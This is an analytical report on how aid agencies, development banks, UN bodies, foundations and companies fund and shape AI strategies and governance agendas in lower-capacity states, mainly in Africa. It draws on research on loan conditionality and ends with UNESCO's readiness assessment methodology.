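# How donor funding shapes AI governance agendas in lower-capacity states

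## Who pays for AI governance work in lower-capacity states

Many governments write their artificial intelligence (AI) policies with money and staff from abroad. Zimbabwe is a recent example. Its president launched a National AI Strategy for 2026–2030 on 13 March 2026, according to African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute*. The strategy had no dedicated budget. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, helped the government prepare it. *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, a critical essay in Just Security, reports that a US foundation paid for UNESCO's help but does not name the foundation.

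A *donor*, or funder, is any outside body that pays for policy work in a country: an aid agency, a development bank, a UN body, a foundation or a company. A *lower-capacity state* is one whose ministries lack the staff, money or technical knowledge to design and enforce a policy without outside help. Because the label describes only ministries, it can apply to a state that has good universities and a lively software industry but almost nobody in government who can draft an AI law.

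Donors often give *technical assistance*, meaning advice, staff, training or consultants, instead of money to the treasury. In February 2026, policy fellows from LSE, the London university, ran sessions in Manila on AI bills then under consideration in the Philippines, and worked with British officials posted there to fit the sessions to local concerns. Much of this help goes into a *national AI strategy*, a government plan for AI that normally lacks the force of law. The plan reflects the *AI governance agenda*, the set of AI problems a government treats as needing action and the order in which it takes them. The order matters as much as the set, because a funder who pays for work on one problem can move it ahead of the others without changing anyone's mind about them.

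Lower-capacity states have little domestic money for AI governance. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored twenty African countries on how far they had moved from writing AI policy to carrying it out. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring framework. Few had a dedicated AI budget, and most relied on donors or general IT funds.

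### The funders

Among aid agencies, the best-documented effort is AI for Development (AI4D), which Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) fund together. Its stated aims are to promote responsible AI policies and spread useful AI applications. In *Three ways Canada can contribute to the global development of artificial intelligence*, Faruqui, a director at IDRC, puts the programme at more than CAD100 million, with networks in more than 35 countries. Faruqui writes that the work helps countries follow their own priorities "while also advancing our [Canada's] economic and security interests".

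Germany works through its development agency, GIZ, which helped Rwanda develop its national AI policy. *Foreign Policy Engagement with African Artificial Intelligence* (Saslow, 2020) described an earlier stage of German funding, when the FAIR Forward programme had five partners: Ghana, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and India. Its aims included technical skills, access to data, and policy frameworks for ethical AI, data protection and privacy. China, Japan and the United Arab Emirates also offer support, mostly infrastructure or training. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) observes that the United States has kept only a limited presence since it dismantled its aid agency, USAID.

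UN bodies often spend money from other donors. An American foundation funded UNESCO's work in Zimbabwe, and Italy supports the AI Hub for Sustainable Development of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), according to TechCabal's *How foreign governments and Big Tech are racing to shape Africa’s AI*. UNESCO's main instrument is a readiness assessment, a structured review of how prepared a country is to use and govern AI. UNESCO does not always carry out these assessments itself, and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, led them in nine African countries. The same centre co-leads an AI safety hub in Cape Town that AI4D funds, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. A ministry can therefore deal with the same experts on a UN project one year and on a project funded by Britain and Canada the next.

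Development banks make loans as well as grants, so their terms can bind a finance ministry. The African Development Bank (AfDB) now has an AI initiative with UNDP, and the World Bank's lending also covers digital policy.

Foundations tend to join projects that others have started. The Gates Foundation co-funds a USD18 million project on African languages with FCDO, IDRC and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and a USD10 million project on computing power with FCDO and IDRC. Community Jameel, another philanthropy, co-funds a smaller alliance, worth over CAD5 million, that tests which AI tools work in poorer countries.

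Funding from companies is awkward because governments may have to regulate them. Google pledged $37 million for AI in Africa in July 2025, most visibly for research, according to TechCabal. It had also committed $2.1 million to support Nigeria's AI strategy, after helping to design the workshop where that strategy took shape. In September 2026, Google joined AfDB, UNDP and Apolitical, a training platform for public servants, in offering African officials free AI courses, according to allAfrica's *UNGA81* (2026). This doesn't make the advice bad, but it means Google is paying to teach the people who will write rules that apply to it.

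Little of the money in these figures is labelled "governance". Most of it pays for laboratories, datasets, computing power and applications. Counting only the governance grants would miss a good deal, because research money can also produce the experts whom governments consult, as it did at the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. AI4D supports the lab as a research laboratory. It has built datasets of crop diseases and Ghanaian accents, worked with Google, and won €1.03 million from the French embassy. Its principal investigator also contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy, and FCDO's office in Ghana now funds the lab separately to deepen its policy work.

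The sums cannot simply be added up, because several funders report the same joint projects. Many funders also coordinate. IDRC and eight others belong to the AI4D Funders Collaborative, which by Faruqui's count has aligned more than CAD200 million of investment. Coordination spares ministries duplicate projects, but it may also leave them with fewer distinct offers to choose from.

### The AI for Development programme since Bletchley

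AI4D began in 2020 as an African programme with CAD20 million from IDRC and Sweden's aid agency, according to its own timeline. Britain joined in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), ministers announced an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, including £38 million from Britain. The goals included creating or expanding at least eight AI laboratories at African universities, making at least five African countries influential in global debates on AI, and helping at least ten countries create "sound regulatory frameworks" for it.

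Britain's share has grown since. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the department's annual review of the programme, reports that FCDO is contributing £53 million to a £63.6 million partnership with IDRC that runs to March 2029. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) reports £58 million. The original £80 million covered a wider group of donors, so the smaller partnership figure does not indicate a shortfall.

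FCDO's review contains a fair amount of information on the programme for the year to March 2025, although Okolo wrote in April 2026 that there had been few updates. By March 2025, AI4D counted twelve laboratories in eleven African countries. British money supported ten of them. Eight of those ten had opened, which was the number promised, and the other two, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, had not. The programme also supported three policy hubs, in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, whose job is to advise governments in their regions.

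The promise about rules is much harder to assess. The nearest measure in FCDO's review is a count of "new policies/regulations informed by AI4D evidence", which met its target of eleven, but a policy can draw on a grantee's paper and still come out just as it would have without it. FCDO reports more specifically that grantees contributed that year to drafting the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and the African Union's continental strategy. This work gave grantees real access, but a strategy is not a regulatory framework, and contributing to a draft does not guarantee a policy. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, reported that South Africa withdrew its AI policy in April 2026 and consequently dropped off the World Bank's map of countries with a strategy.

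FCDO has also changed how it defines success. It reclassified the number of policies informed from an outcome (a change in the world) to an output (something the programme produces). It now judges the policy outcome by how many African and Asian countries improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. AI4D helps pay for that index (AI4D, *Global Index on Responsible AI*), and the Global Center on AI Governance, which also advises governments, compiles it. AI4D describes the index as independent, and it may well be, but the arrangement is still uncomfortable. A country's score can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI4D. The second edition, covering 135 countries, appeared in July 2026 (Kuria 2026, *AI4D at AI for Good and Geneva AI Week 2026*). FCDO had said in advance that it expected to report a positive result.

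In February 2026 the British government announced support for an African languages hub, a computing hub in Cape Town and an Asian observatory on responsible AI. LIRNEasia (2026), a policy research organisation that leads the observatory with three partners, describes it as a three-year effort meant partly to inform AI policy and regulation in the region.

The ten-country promise remains a 2030 target in Britain's digital development strategy, but it is unclear whether it is still funded. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, searched the department's spending plans and found a single line for global technology, worth £70 million over three years, with no allocation tied to the target. He could not establish whether that line includes AI4D. He also notes that FCDO cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56% against 2024/25 levels over the same period.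 A ministry planning its AI law around British help has reason to ask for written confirmation of the amount.

### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

AfDB and UNDP launched a much larger venture at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. On 12 October, UNDP (2026) described the plan as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years. The $10 billion is to be raised from governments, development finance institutions and private investors, and is not a grant that AfDB and UNDP have set aside. The two bodies hope the venture will contribute to 25 million jobs and a $1 trillion rise in Africa's output by 2035.

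AfDB and UNDP will start with five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027. In each country, a single analysis first identifies where AI could raise productivity. The partners then prepare public and private projects until they are ready for financing, and finally bring governments and investors together to fund them.

This is an investment programme whose stated purpose is not governance, but it affects governance through its first stage, the diagnosis. A diagnosis focused on productivity in farming, retail, manufacturing, finance and health will identify obstacles such as missing data or weak power supply. It is less likely to identify surveillance or election disinformation. If a large pool of finance follows the diagnosis, ministries have a strong incentive to address those productivity problems first.

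### How many strategies there are

African governments have adopted AI strategies quickly, though counts differ. In July 2020, Saslow found only Kenya's. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists Mauritius first, in 2018, followed by Egypt in 2020 and Rwanda and Tunisia in 2022. The OECD dates seem more reliable, since Kenya published its current national strategy only in 2025.

By September 2025, fifteen of the African Union's 55 members had a national AI strategy or policy (twelve strategies and three policies), according to *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025). Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia published theirs in 2024, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Namibia followed in the first three months of 2025, so more than half of the fifteen appeared within fifteen months. Okolo counts over twenty as of April 2026, but she includes policy frameworks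 more broadly, which may explain part of the increase. Gabon's officials and their "development partners" reviewed a draft strategy in November 2026, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026).

The closest figures for comparison beyond Africa come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which counts the topics that national frameworks cover, not the number of strategies. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that frameworks across the Global South covered an average of 2.5 topics in the index's first edition and 4.7 in its second. The expansion is therefore not unique to Africa. Implementation lags behind policy across the Global South too. The index's researchers found evidence of implementation in 45% of cases where Global South countries had an active framework,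 compared with 55% worldwide.

### Why a matching policy does not prove influence

The rush of strategies coincided with the growth of donor money, but the timing alone doesn't show that the money caused it. A donor's influence is the difference between what governments did and what they would have done without the money. Suppose a donor funds AI policy work in ten countries and eight of them adopt strategies in line with its views. If those eight would have written the same strategies anyway, the donor had no influence over policy, even though it could still report eight matches.

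Governments may already have shared their donors' priorities. Ministers from Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria all spoke warmly of the partnership in the Bletchley announcement, but this is thin evidence because ministers seldom criticise a donor in its own press release. Zimbabwe's draft strategy was nearly complete when UNESCO pledged money and help in July 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *UNESCO Backs Zimbabwe’s Development of National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). But UNESCO had already carried out a readiness assessment. Cabinet approved the resulting report in June, and a minister later presented the strategy as following from it, according to Made's *Govt unveils national AI strategy*. The draft therefore doesn't show what Zimbabwe wanted before UNESCO became involved.

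Even when donors and governments agree on what a strategy should contain, donors can influence when it gets written. A ministry may want a strategy for years but lack the staff to write it. Outside help can be a good use of aid in that case, though it may only speed up the strategy without changing its contents.

Donors choose where to work, and they have good reason to prefer countries with interested ministers and capable universities, where a project is likely to succeed. AfDB and UNDP invite governments to join AI 10 Billion, and the first to accept will probably be those already keen on AI. Comparing funded countries with unfunded ones would then make this earlier interest look like an effect of the funding.

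A ministry and a donor may also agree because both are following someone else. The African Union's continental strategy, which its members endorsed in July 2024, recommends that they write national strategies. A ministry and a donor could both take that advice without either having influenced the other. But AI4D's grantees helped draft the continental strategy, so it may carry some donor influence itself. African researchers with a British or Canadian grant have their own views, though, and are not necessarily passing on the funder's.

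Dated drafts would do the most to distinguish between these explanations. The strongest evidence of a funder's influence would be a provision that appeared only after the funder arrived, especially one the ministry had earlier resisted. Distinctive content also helps rule out a common source. For example, Just Security notes that Nigeria's strategy describes itself as "guided" by a Google report that recommends cloud-first policies for governments. Such borrowing suggests Google's influence rather than the African Union's, but it cannot show whether Nigerian officials already wanted a cloud-first policy.

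To test for selection, researchers need to know how the donor chose its countries and which governments asked for help but did not get it. AI 10 Billion could provide an unusually good test. If five countries start now and fifteen more join by the end of 2027, researchers can compare the agendas of the early group with those of governments still waiting. This comparison works only if the order of entry does not simply reflect governments' enthusiasm, so AfDB and UNDP would need to publish how they set the order.

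Aid cuts can also help show whether a ministry believes in its agenda. A ministry that keeps the same agenda after the money stops probably believed in it, or has come to. Dropping the agenda is harder to interpret, because the ministry may never have cared or may have run out of staff. Interviews can help researchers tell which, provided they allow for the incentives on both sides. Officials like to present a policy as their own, while programme managers with a target of eleven informed policies have an incentive to report that many. Loan agreements are less prone to this bias because lender and borrower write down the required policy, and usually its due date, before the money moves.

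## Conditions attached to aid and loans

*Conditionality* means making aid or a loan depend on the recipient adopting a stated policy, and it is the most direct way for a donor to influence a government's agenda. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly through World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans to governments in economic trouble. Those loans concerned areas such as trade, taxes and state-owned companies, so any lessons for AI policy are drawn by analogy.

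### How a condition works

*IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) describes how the IMF attaches conditions to its loans. A government that wants a loan agrees to a package of policies and sets out its promises in a letter of intent. Some promises are *prior actions*, which the government must carry out before it gets the money. Others are performance targets with later deadlines. The IMF pays in instalments and reviews progress, usually every three or six months, before releasing the next one. A government that misses a binding target has to ask the IMF's Executive Board for a waiver, and the request can hurt its reputation with investors. IMF staff have more discretion over softer targets, called benchmarks.

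Conditions also differ in how much choice they leave the government. A ceiling on the budget deficit lets it choose between raising taxes and cutting spending, while a requirement to privatise the telephone company sets the method as well as the goal. In digital policy, a lender could ask a government to keep the data in its identity system safe, or it could ask for a data protection law with a commission to enforce it.

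The World Bank's *policy loans* pay a government for reforms it has already adopted, and the money goes into the general budget. In November 2024 the Philippines signed such a loan, worth $750 million, for its "digital transformation". Manila Bulletin's *Philippines to accelerate digital shift with new World Bank loan* (2024) describes several actions the government had to take before the Bank's board approved the money. The government revived a scheme to harmonise IT systems across agencies, passed a law against financial scams, and issued rules for online commerce. None of the actions the article describes concerns AI.

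*Results-based loans* pay out when a government reaches agreed results, so a government that achieves some of them can receive part of the money. The European Union's €6 billion fund for the Western Balkans, which mixes loans with grants, works much like this. Each government writes a Reform Agenda for the European Commission's approval. According to the Commission's *Reform and Growth Facility for the Western Balkans*, the agenda splits reforms into steps, and each step has a deadline and is a condition for payment. Montenegro had completed 12 of 25 steps and drawn 38 per cent of the money when Mondo published *Serbia to receive 57 million euros from Growth Plan*.

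Paying for results works only if someone can measure them. Clist (2015), in *Payment by Results*, warns that good measures are hard to find and that poor ones can show success where there is none. AI policy seems especially prone to this problem, because a donor can easily check whether a government has published an AI strategy, but will find it much harder to check whether officials can now spot and stop a harmful system.

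Grants need no repayment. A donor can attach conditions to them, but its main threat is to stop paying or refuse the next grant. Grants can also lead to loans. The World Bank opened a digital centre in Korea in December 2025, and the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2026) describes the centre's grants as linked to the Bank's current and planned lending. A small grant with no policy conditions may therefore be a ministry's first step towards a loan with several.

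### Why the threat to withhold money is often weak

Suppose a donor wants a reform that the government dislikes. The government will adopt it for the sake of the money only if refusing would cost more, on average, than the reform itself:

*chance that the donor withholds the money × value of the money to the government > political cost of the reform*

In a hypothetical example, a loan is worth $100 million to the government, and the political damage from the reform is equivalent to losing $40 million. If the donor is certain to withhold the loan unless the government reforms, refusing costs $100 million and the government reforms. If the chance is only 25%, refusing costs $25 million on average and the government refuses. The threat works only when the government believes the chance is above 40%.

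If the government refuses the loan's conditions, the loan's managers must decide whether to withhold the money. Withholding it would be as bad for them as losing $30 million, because their budget would go unspent, the country might stop repaying its old loans, and diplomats would complain. Releasing it would damage their credibility, but that would be only as bad as losing $10 million, so they will release it. The government can work this out in advance, so it expects to lose almost nothing by refusing. Doubling the loan doesn't help, because the expected loss would still be almost nothing, and a larger unspent loan is even more awkward for the managers.

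With prior actions, the donor pays only after the government has acted, so the government cannot take the money and do nothing. But a donor that is keen to lend can settle for an easier action, and the government can reverse the reform once it has the money. The European Commission therefore keeps checking after it pays. A Commission source told CE Report that weakening or cancelling a reform may count as a reversal of the government's commitment (*EU links funding to reforms under Western Balkans Growth Plan*).

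The donor's incentives in this example are realistic. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, quote a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who observed that donors and recipients are both rewarded for moving large sums. Parliaments and boards notice unspent money and may cut the next year's budget. By the time anyone evaluates the results, most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs. Reinsberg and colleagues, in a study of IMF lending, find that governments accept over-ambitious programmes to get credit, often expecting the IMF to renegotiate or forgive the conditions they miss.

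Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposed a way to make the threat credible. A donor would promise one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to their performance. Money withheld from one government would go to another, so the managers would no longer have to explain an unspent budget. In the invented example, this might cut their cost of withholding from $30 million to $5 million. Paying a government that had refused would still cost them $10 million, so they would withhold the money. Svensson acknowledged that managers might resist a scheme that gave them less discretion and harder decisions.

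In the model, even a 10% chance of losing the loan will persuade the government to adopt a reform that costs it only $5 million. A government probably gives up little by adopting a national AI strategy that has no budget and no legal force, but it could give up a great deal by passing a law that lets a regulator stop the police from using facial recognition. Conditions might therefore lead governments to adopt strategies fairly easily, but hardly ever to accept restraints on the state. A government also loses less by refusing if it can turn to another lender, such as China.

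The model's biggest simplification is that it treats the government as a single person. A minister who wants a reform may welcome a condition because it helps to defeat colleagues who don't. Ramcharan's *How Does Conditional Aid (Not) Work?* (2002) models this possibility, with the threatened punishment affecting how far a government can push through unwelcome changes. It also seems to happen in practice. Devpolicy Blog's *How new is 'new conditionality'?* (2017) discusses case studies in which domestic reformers often used conditions for their own ends, sometimes against the wishes of political leaders. In such cases, it is misleading to say that the policy was simply imposed from abroad.

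### What the loans achieved

Killick (1997), in *Principals, Agents and the Failings of Conditionality*, studied 21 developing countries, mainly through their experience with World Bank programmes. He found that donors often could not arrange rewards and punishments strong enough to overcome a real conflict of interest with the government, and had particular trouble punishing governments that ignored conditions. When the two sides seriously disagreed, domestic politics usually had more influence than the donor's conditions.

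Dollar and Svensson tested this on a much larger scale, with a database of 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank. They had nearly complete data for 182 loans. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board and not to management, had judged 117 of these successful and 65 (36%) failures. The successful loans had 45 conditions on average and the failed ones had 44. They were also about the same size, at $160 million and $153 million.

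Politics mattered far more. Elected governments had received half of the successful loans but only a third of the failed ones. Dollar and Svensson estimated that, other things equal, a recently elected government had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Political variables alone correctly predicted the result for 75% of programmes, a modest improvement on guessing "success" every time, which would have been right for nearly two-thirds.

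The Bank's staff spent 101 weeks supervising the average failed loan and 69 weeks supervising the average successful one, probably because they put more effort into loans that were already going badly, not because supervision caused failure. Dollar and Svensson adjusted for this by using features such as a country's population and region, which affected the staff time a loan received but not, as far as they could tell, its chance of success. After the adjustment, neither preparation nor supervision had any detectable effect on a loan's success. They concluded that donors should look for reformers rather than try to create them.

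Every programme Dollar and Svensson studied had a loan with conditions, so, as they point out, they could not compare reform with conditions to reform without them. They showed that adding one more condition to a loan that already had 45 would probably achieve nothing, but the first few conditions may still have mattered.

There is better evidence that donors did not punish governments for failing to reform. Svensson examined some 200 adjustment programmes and found that donors' decisions to pay did not depend on whether governments reformed. Many governments kept borrowing. Easterly (2005), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, looked at the 20 countries that received the most repeated adjustment loans between 1980 and 1999. None both grew at a reasonable rate and avoided serious policy distortions.

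The IMF has been more willing to stop paying, at least for a while. Killick (2004), in *Politics, Evidence and the New Aid Agenda*, cites figures showing that the share of IMF programmes that paid out less than half of the agreed money rose from 29% in 1983–87 to 46% in 1993–97. However, Killick also cites research that found little connection between a government's past compliance and its future IMF credit, so a government that lost an instalment could still expect another loan later.

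Compliance may have improved since the early studies. The World Bank rated about 60% of its adjustment loans satisfactory in the 1980s and 86% in 1999–2000. In a review of 24 IMF operations, borrowers had fully implemented 65% of conditions and ignored 10%. Killick thought the evidence was too mixed for a firm verdict, which seems fair. Lenders that choose more willing governments will get better compliance even if their threats are no stronger.

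### How conditions can fail and still narrow a government's choices

Kentikelenis and colleagues give reason to think that conditions matter even if governments ignore many of them. They searched 4,590 IMF documents from 1985 to 2014 and extracted 55,465 conditions covering 131 countries. They were interested in *policy space*, a government's freedom to choose how it deals with its economic problems. Mauritania had IMF programmes in 25 of those 30 years and accumulated 1,058 conditions, or about 42 per programme year.

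The IMF's "streamlining" initiative, which began in the early 2000s, was meant to reduce loan conditions and leave governments more room to set policy. The median number of conditions in force fell from about 42 a year in 1996–2007 to between 33 and 35 just after the financial crisis, but reached 44 in 2014. *Structural* conditions, which prescribe particular reforms, averaged 12.1 per programme in 2014, the same as in 2001–07. Kentikelenis and colleagues also found that 63% of programmes in 2014 required at least one institutional reform, a category that includes legal systems and business regulation. Digital regulation would fit in this category.

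These counts treat privatising a power company and publishing a report as one condition each. Kentikelenis and colleagues recorded what governments promised, not what they did. They also deliberately did not consider whether governments wanted the policies anyway, so the 55,465 conditions must include some that did not restrict the government that agreed to them.

Even so, the two bodies of evidence are consistent. A government can promise thirty reforms, carry out half of them and later reverse a few, while the promises still determine how its officials spend the year. This matters most in lower-capacity states. If a ministry has two lawyers who understand technology and both are drafting the law that a loan requires, other drafting has to wait, so the condition has reordered the government's agenda whatever happens to the law. *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid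 Conditionality*, a United Nations University working paper on aid in general, similarly accepts that conditions cannot ensure sustained reform by an unwilling government but argues that donors still influence policy in other ways.

### The Paris Declaration and the turn to ownership

By the late 1990s many aid officials had accepted much of this criticism. They responded by promoting *ownership*, meaning the recipient government's real control over choosing and designing a policy. The World Bank and the IMF asked poor countries to write their own poverty reduction strategies, which the lenders would then endorse. Killick doubted that this gave governments more freedom. Tanzania's delegate told a meeting in 2001 that his country faced 13 specific conditions for debt relief, on top of the lenders' usual ones.

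The Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, which donors and recipients endorsed in 2005, made ownership the first of its five principles. The declaration still allowed conditions, although it is often described as replacing them with ownership. Donors promised to draw their conditions, whenever possible, from the recipient's development strategy, and to add others only with a sound justification.

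Donors and recipients met only one of the thirteen targets set for 2010, according to the OECD's final monitoring survey in 2011. On ownership, just over a third of the countries surveyed had a development strategy that met the required standard, against a target of three-quarters. This test was fairly lenient because it measured the quality of the strategy, not whether the government had the final word on it. The target they met was for coordinating technical assistance, the form that much help with AI policy now takes.

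Devpolicy Blog describes a marked shift among donors towards discussing policy with governments and attaching conditions to priorities that governments already had. It argues that conditionality had changed but not ended.

If donors follow the Paris approach and take their conditions from a country's own strategy, whoever helps write the strategy also helps decide what later loans can require. An AI strategy written with a donor's help could become the "nationally owned" basis for a condition a few years later. No such case has come to light in AI policy so far, but a ministry still has good reason to read a draft strategy as carefully as a loan agreement.

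### Conditions on digital policy

Nigeria is the clearest case of a condition on digital policy. In February 2020 the World Bank approved a project to give more Nigerians a national identity number. The Bank committed $115 million, the French Development Agency $100 million and the European Investment Bank $215 million. None of the three would pay for enrolling people until Nigeria had a data protection law. The project's coordinator, Solomon Odole, said in Biometric Update's *Data security rules needed for Nepalese digital ID, Nigeria's World Bank funding* that "the data protection law or enactment is a disbursement condition of the project."

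Nigeria enacted the law in June 2023, more than three years after the Bank approved the project. The law created a commission to regulate the use of personal data. Nairametrics' *ID4D project Nigeria unlocks release of funds with data protection law* (2023) quotes the Bank's statement that enactment allowed all three lenders to lift the condition. The Bank then raised its rating of the project from "moderately unsatisfactory" to "moderately satisfactory".

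Another condition required Nigeria to amend the law governing its identity commission so that the system would be inclusive and non-discriminatory. ID Tech's *World Bank Expands Nigeria's Digital ID Target to 180 Million* reports that the amendment had passed two readings in the National Assembly. The World Bank attributes the project's 22 months of delay partly to waiting for the required data protection law, along with slow recruitment and frequent changes of coordinator. The World Bank's *Nigeria Digital Identification for Development Project* records that the Bank had paid out about 53% of its share, with the project due to close in June 2026.

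The threat seems to have worked, which is unusual given the older evidence. The lenders may have been able to hold their position for three years because they blocked only the money for enrolment, which was easier than cancelling the whole project. All three also set the same condition, so Nigeria could not avoid it by turning to another of them. But politics may have mattered more. Bola Tinubu signed the law about two weeks after he became president, which fits Dollar and Svensson's finding that newly elected governments are the most likely to reform. The law also did not guarantee that Nigerians' data would be safe, and campaigners later found identity numbers on sale online.

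The World Bank regards attaching such conditions to its lending as a success. Its *Trust by Design* (2026) describes data protection laws, cybersecurity frameworks and "AI governance architecture" as "tied directly to government budget support agreements". Its example is Cameroon, where a 2024 law on civil registration was a prior action for a policy loan. The law allows digital registration and strengthens data protection, but it is not an AI law. None of the other results the Bank lists are AI laws either, and most are national teams that respond to cyber incidents.

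The Bank also plans to put cybersecurity and data protection requirements into the agreements that countries sign for digital finance, but it addresses AI in a separate plan for "Country Compacts for Digital and AI". These compacts would include commitments on what the Bank calls digital trust. They would be a form of conditionality if they determined when the Bank pays, and a form of advice if they only recorded shared aims.

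Other digital loans have conditions that have little to do with regulating technology. TechCabal's *World Bank ties Nigeria's Project BRIDGE $500m loan to strict milestones* (2025) covers a World Bank loan for Nigeria's broadband network. Before the first major payment, Nigeria must set up a company led by private investors, and the Bank must approve its articles of association and shareholder agreements. This gives the Bank considerable influence over who will own and run the network, though not through AI or data rules.

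The EU explicitly ties some of its aid to digital policy. According to Agence Europe's *Commission releases nearly €160 million for Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia*, the European Commission released €65.7 million to North Macedonia in May 2026 for reforms in education and digitalisation. The Western Balkan governments also want to join the EU, so they have a reason to adopt its digital rules even without the payments. It would therefore be hard to tell whether the payments or the prospect of membership had persuaded them.

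Loans that withhold money until a government adopts an AI strategy, passes an AI law or creates an AI regulator are hard to find. The published cases of loan conditions concern identity, personal data, cybersecurity and telecommunications. AI conditions may well exist in loan documents that have attracted no attention. *World Bank Development Policy Operations* (2026) is a public database with the text of 11,628 prior actions from the Bank's policy loans between 2004 and 2024. Searching it for AI could show fairly easily whether those loans included AI conditions, but would miss conditions in project loans like Nigeria's and the period since 2024, when most of the growth in AI lending has occurred.

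Conditions that require a data protection law also affect AI. Such a law can limit the data that companies and ministries use to train their systems, and it creates a regulator that may later take on AI. A government that passes one to release a loan has therefore already made part of its AI policy, perhaps without discussing AI. This puts privacy first on the agenda, which is a reasonable place to start, but a government more worried about election disinformation or dependence on foreign cloud companies might have started elsewhere.

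### The World Bank's AI lending and advice

The World Bank launched its first digital strategy in Seoul on 20 October 2026. Its four priorities are reliable connections, affordable devices and data, digital services and skills, and preparing countries to benefit from AI. The first two address low internet use in poorer countries. *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* (Paul, 2026) reports that 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries.

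The World Bank is promoting what its president, Ajay Banga, calls "small AI", meaning tools for particular tasks and local conditions. IANS's *World Bank unveils first digital strategy* (2026) gives examples such as identifying crop diseases, helping health workers and managing a shop's stock. The Bank will also offer shared computing power, starting in Africa and Latin America, so that countries can pay for what they use instead of building expensive national data centres. It will combine loans with policy advice, private investment and guarantees, and it describes privacy, cybersecurity and protection against fraud as essential.

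This is a sensible programme for countries with little money. It also reflects a view that the main AI problem is that poor countries might miss the benefits, and that the main safeguards concern data and fraud. The World Bank's *Data and AI* has the same priorities, and describes the Bank's policy work as supporting responsible adoption, reducing barriers and encouraging experiments. A finance minister who hopes for a loan can see what kind of AI project the Bank likes to fund, and can propose one without the Bank making it a written condition.

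In July 2026 the World Bank pledged to support the rollout of Egypt's second national AI strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank Pledges Support for Egypt's Second National AI Strategy Rollout*). The strategy already existed, so the pledge cannot have determined its contents, but the support can still affect which parts Egypt carries out. If the Bank pays for skills and digital industry but not for supervision of AI systems, the funded parts will probably move ahead while the others wait for money from the national budget.

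Mauritania, the country with the 1,058 IMF conditions, has also agreed to borrow more from the World Bank under a regional digital programme that now covers AI infrastructure and local training, according to iAfrica. In Asia and the Pacific, the Asian Development Bank's digital strategy for 2026–30 covers privacy, data governance and responsible AI, according to Digital Watch's *Asian Development Bank launches digital transformation strategy focused on AI and inclusion*. Both banks are offering governments money and expertise for AI, and neither announcement lists an AI law that a government must pass first.

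If binding AI conditions are as rare as they appear, donors must influence AI policy mostly through softer channels, such as diagnosing a country's needs, training officials and helping to draft documents. These channels are not necessarily weaker than conditions. Killick concluded in 1997 that donors had contributed most to policy reform by influencing the ideas of the time and by persuading governments through regular contact. AI policy seems even more open to persuasion than the economic policies he studied, because many ministries have no settled position on AI.

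Softer influence is also harder to trace. A journalist or member of parliament who obtains a loan agreement can object to its conditions, but advice often leaves no comparable record. A consultant may suggest that a ministry address data protection before surveillance, and the ministry may agree without either of them recording that another order was possible.

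## How readiness assessments define the problem

Unlike much advice, a readiness assessment usually leaves a record. It starts from a list of questions and normally ends in recommendations, so a reader can compare the two. The most widely used is probably UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. In a submission to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) said more than 70 countries were carrying out a RAM.

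### What UNESCO measures

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) divides readiness into five dimensions. Each mixes statistics, mostly from international databases, with questions that a national team answers in writing.

| Dimension | Examples of what the national team reports |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether the country has an AI strategy, a data protection law and rules for buying AI systems |
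| Social and cultural | The gender gap in internet use, trust in AI, and whether data exist to train AI in the country's languages |
| Scientific and educational | AI publications, AI patents and "Kaggle grandmasters" (top competitors on a data science website) per head |
| Economic | The share of job adverts that require AI skills, and what companies spend on AI services |
| Technical and infrastructural | Data centres per head, internet speed and access to electricity |

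For most laws and policies, UNESCO asks whether the country has one and then whether anyone has assessed how well it works. It asks ten follow-up questions about a national AI strategy, including whether it has a budget, an implementation plan and a body in charge. This is much better than counting strategies. One of the ten is about whether a diverse team created the strategy, but none covers who paid for the work or whether foreign organisations helped draft it. That gap is surprising because the tool is for governments that often depend on outside help.

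The first question in the RAM is whether the government plans to implement UNESCO's Recommendation, perhaps through a national AI ethics commission. This is reasonable, since the governments adopted the Recommendation themselves, but it means the assessment already reflects UNESCO's priorities before the national team has met.

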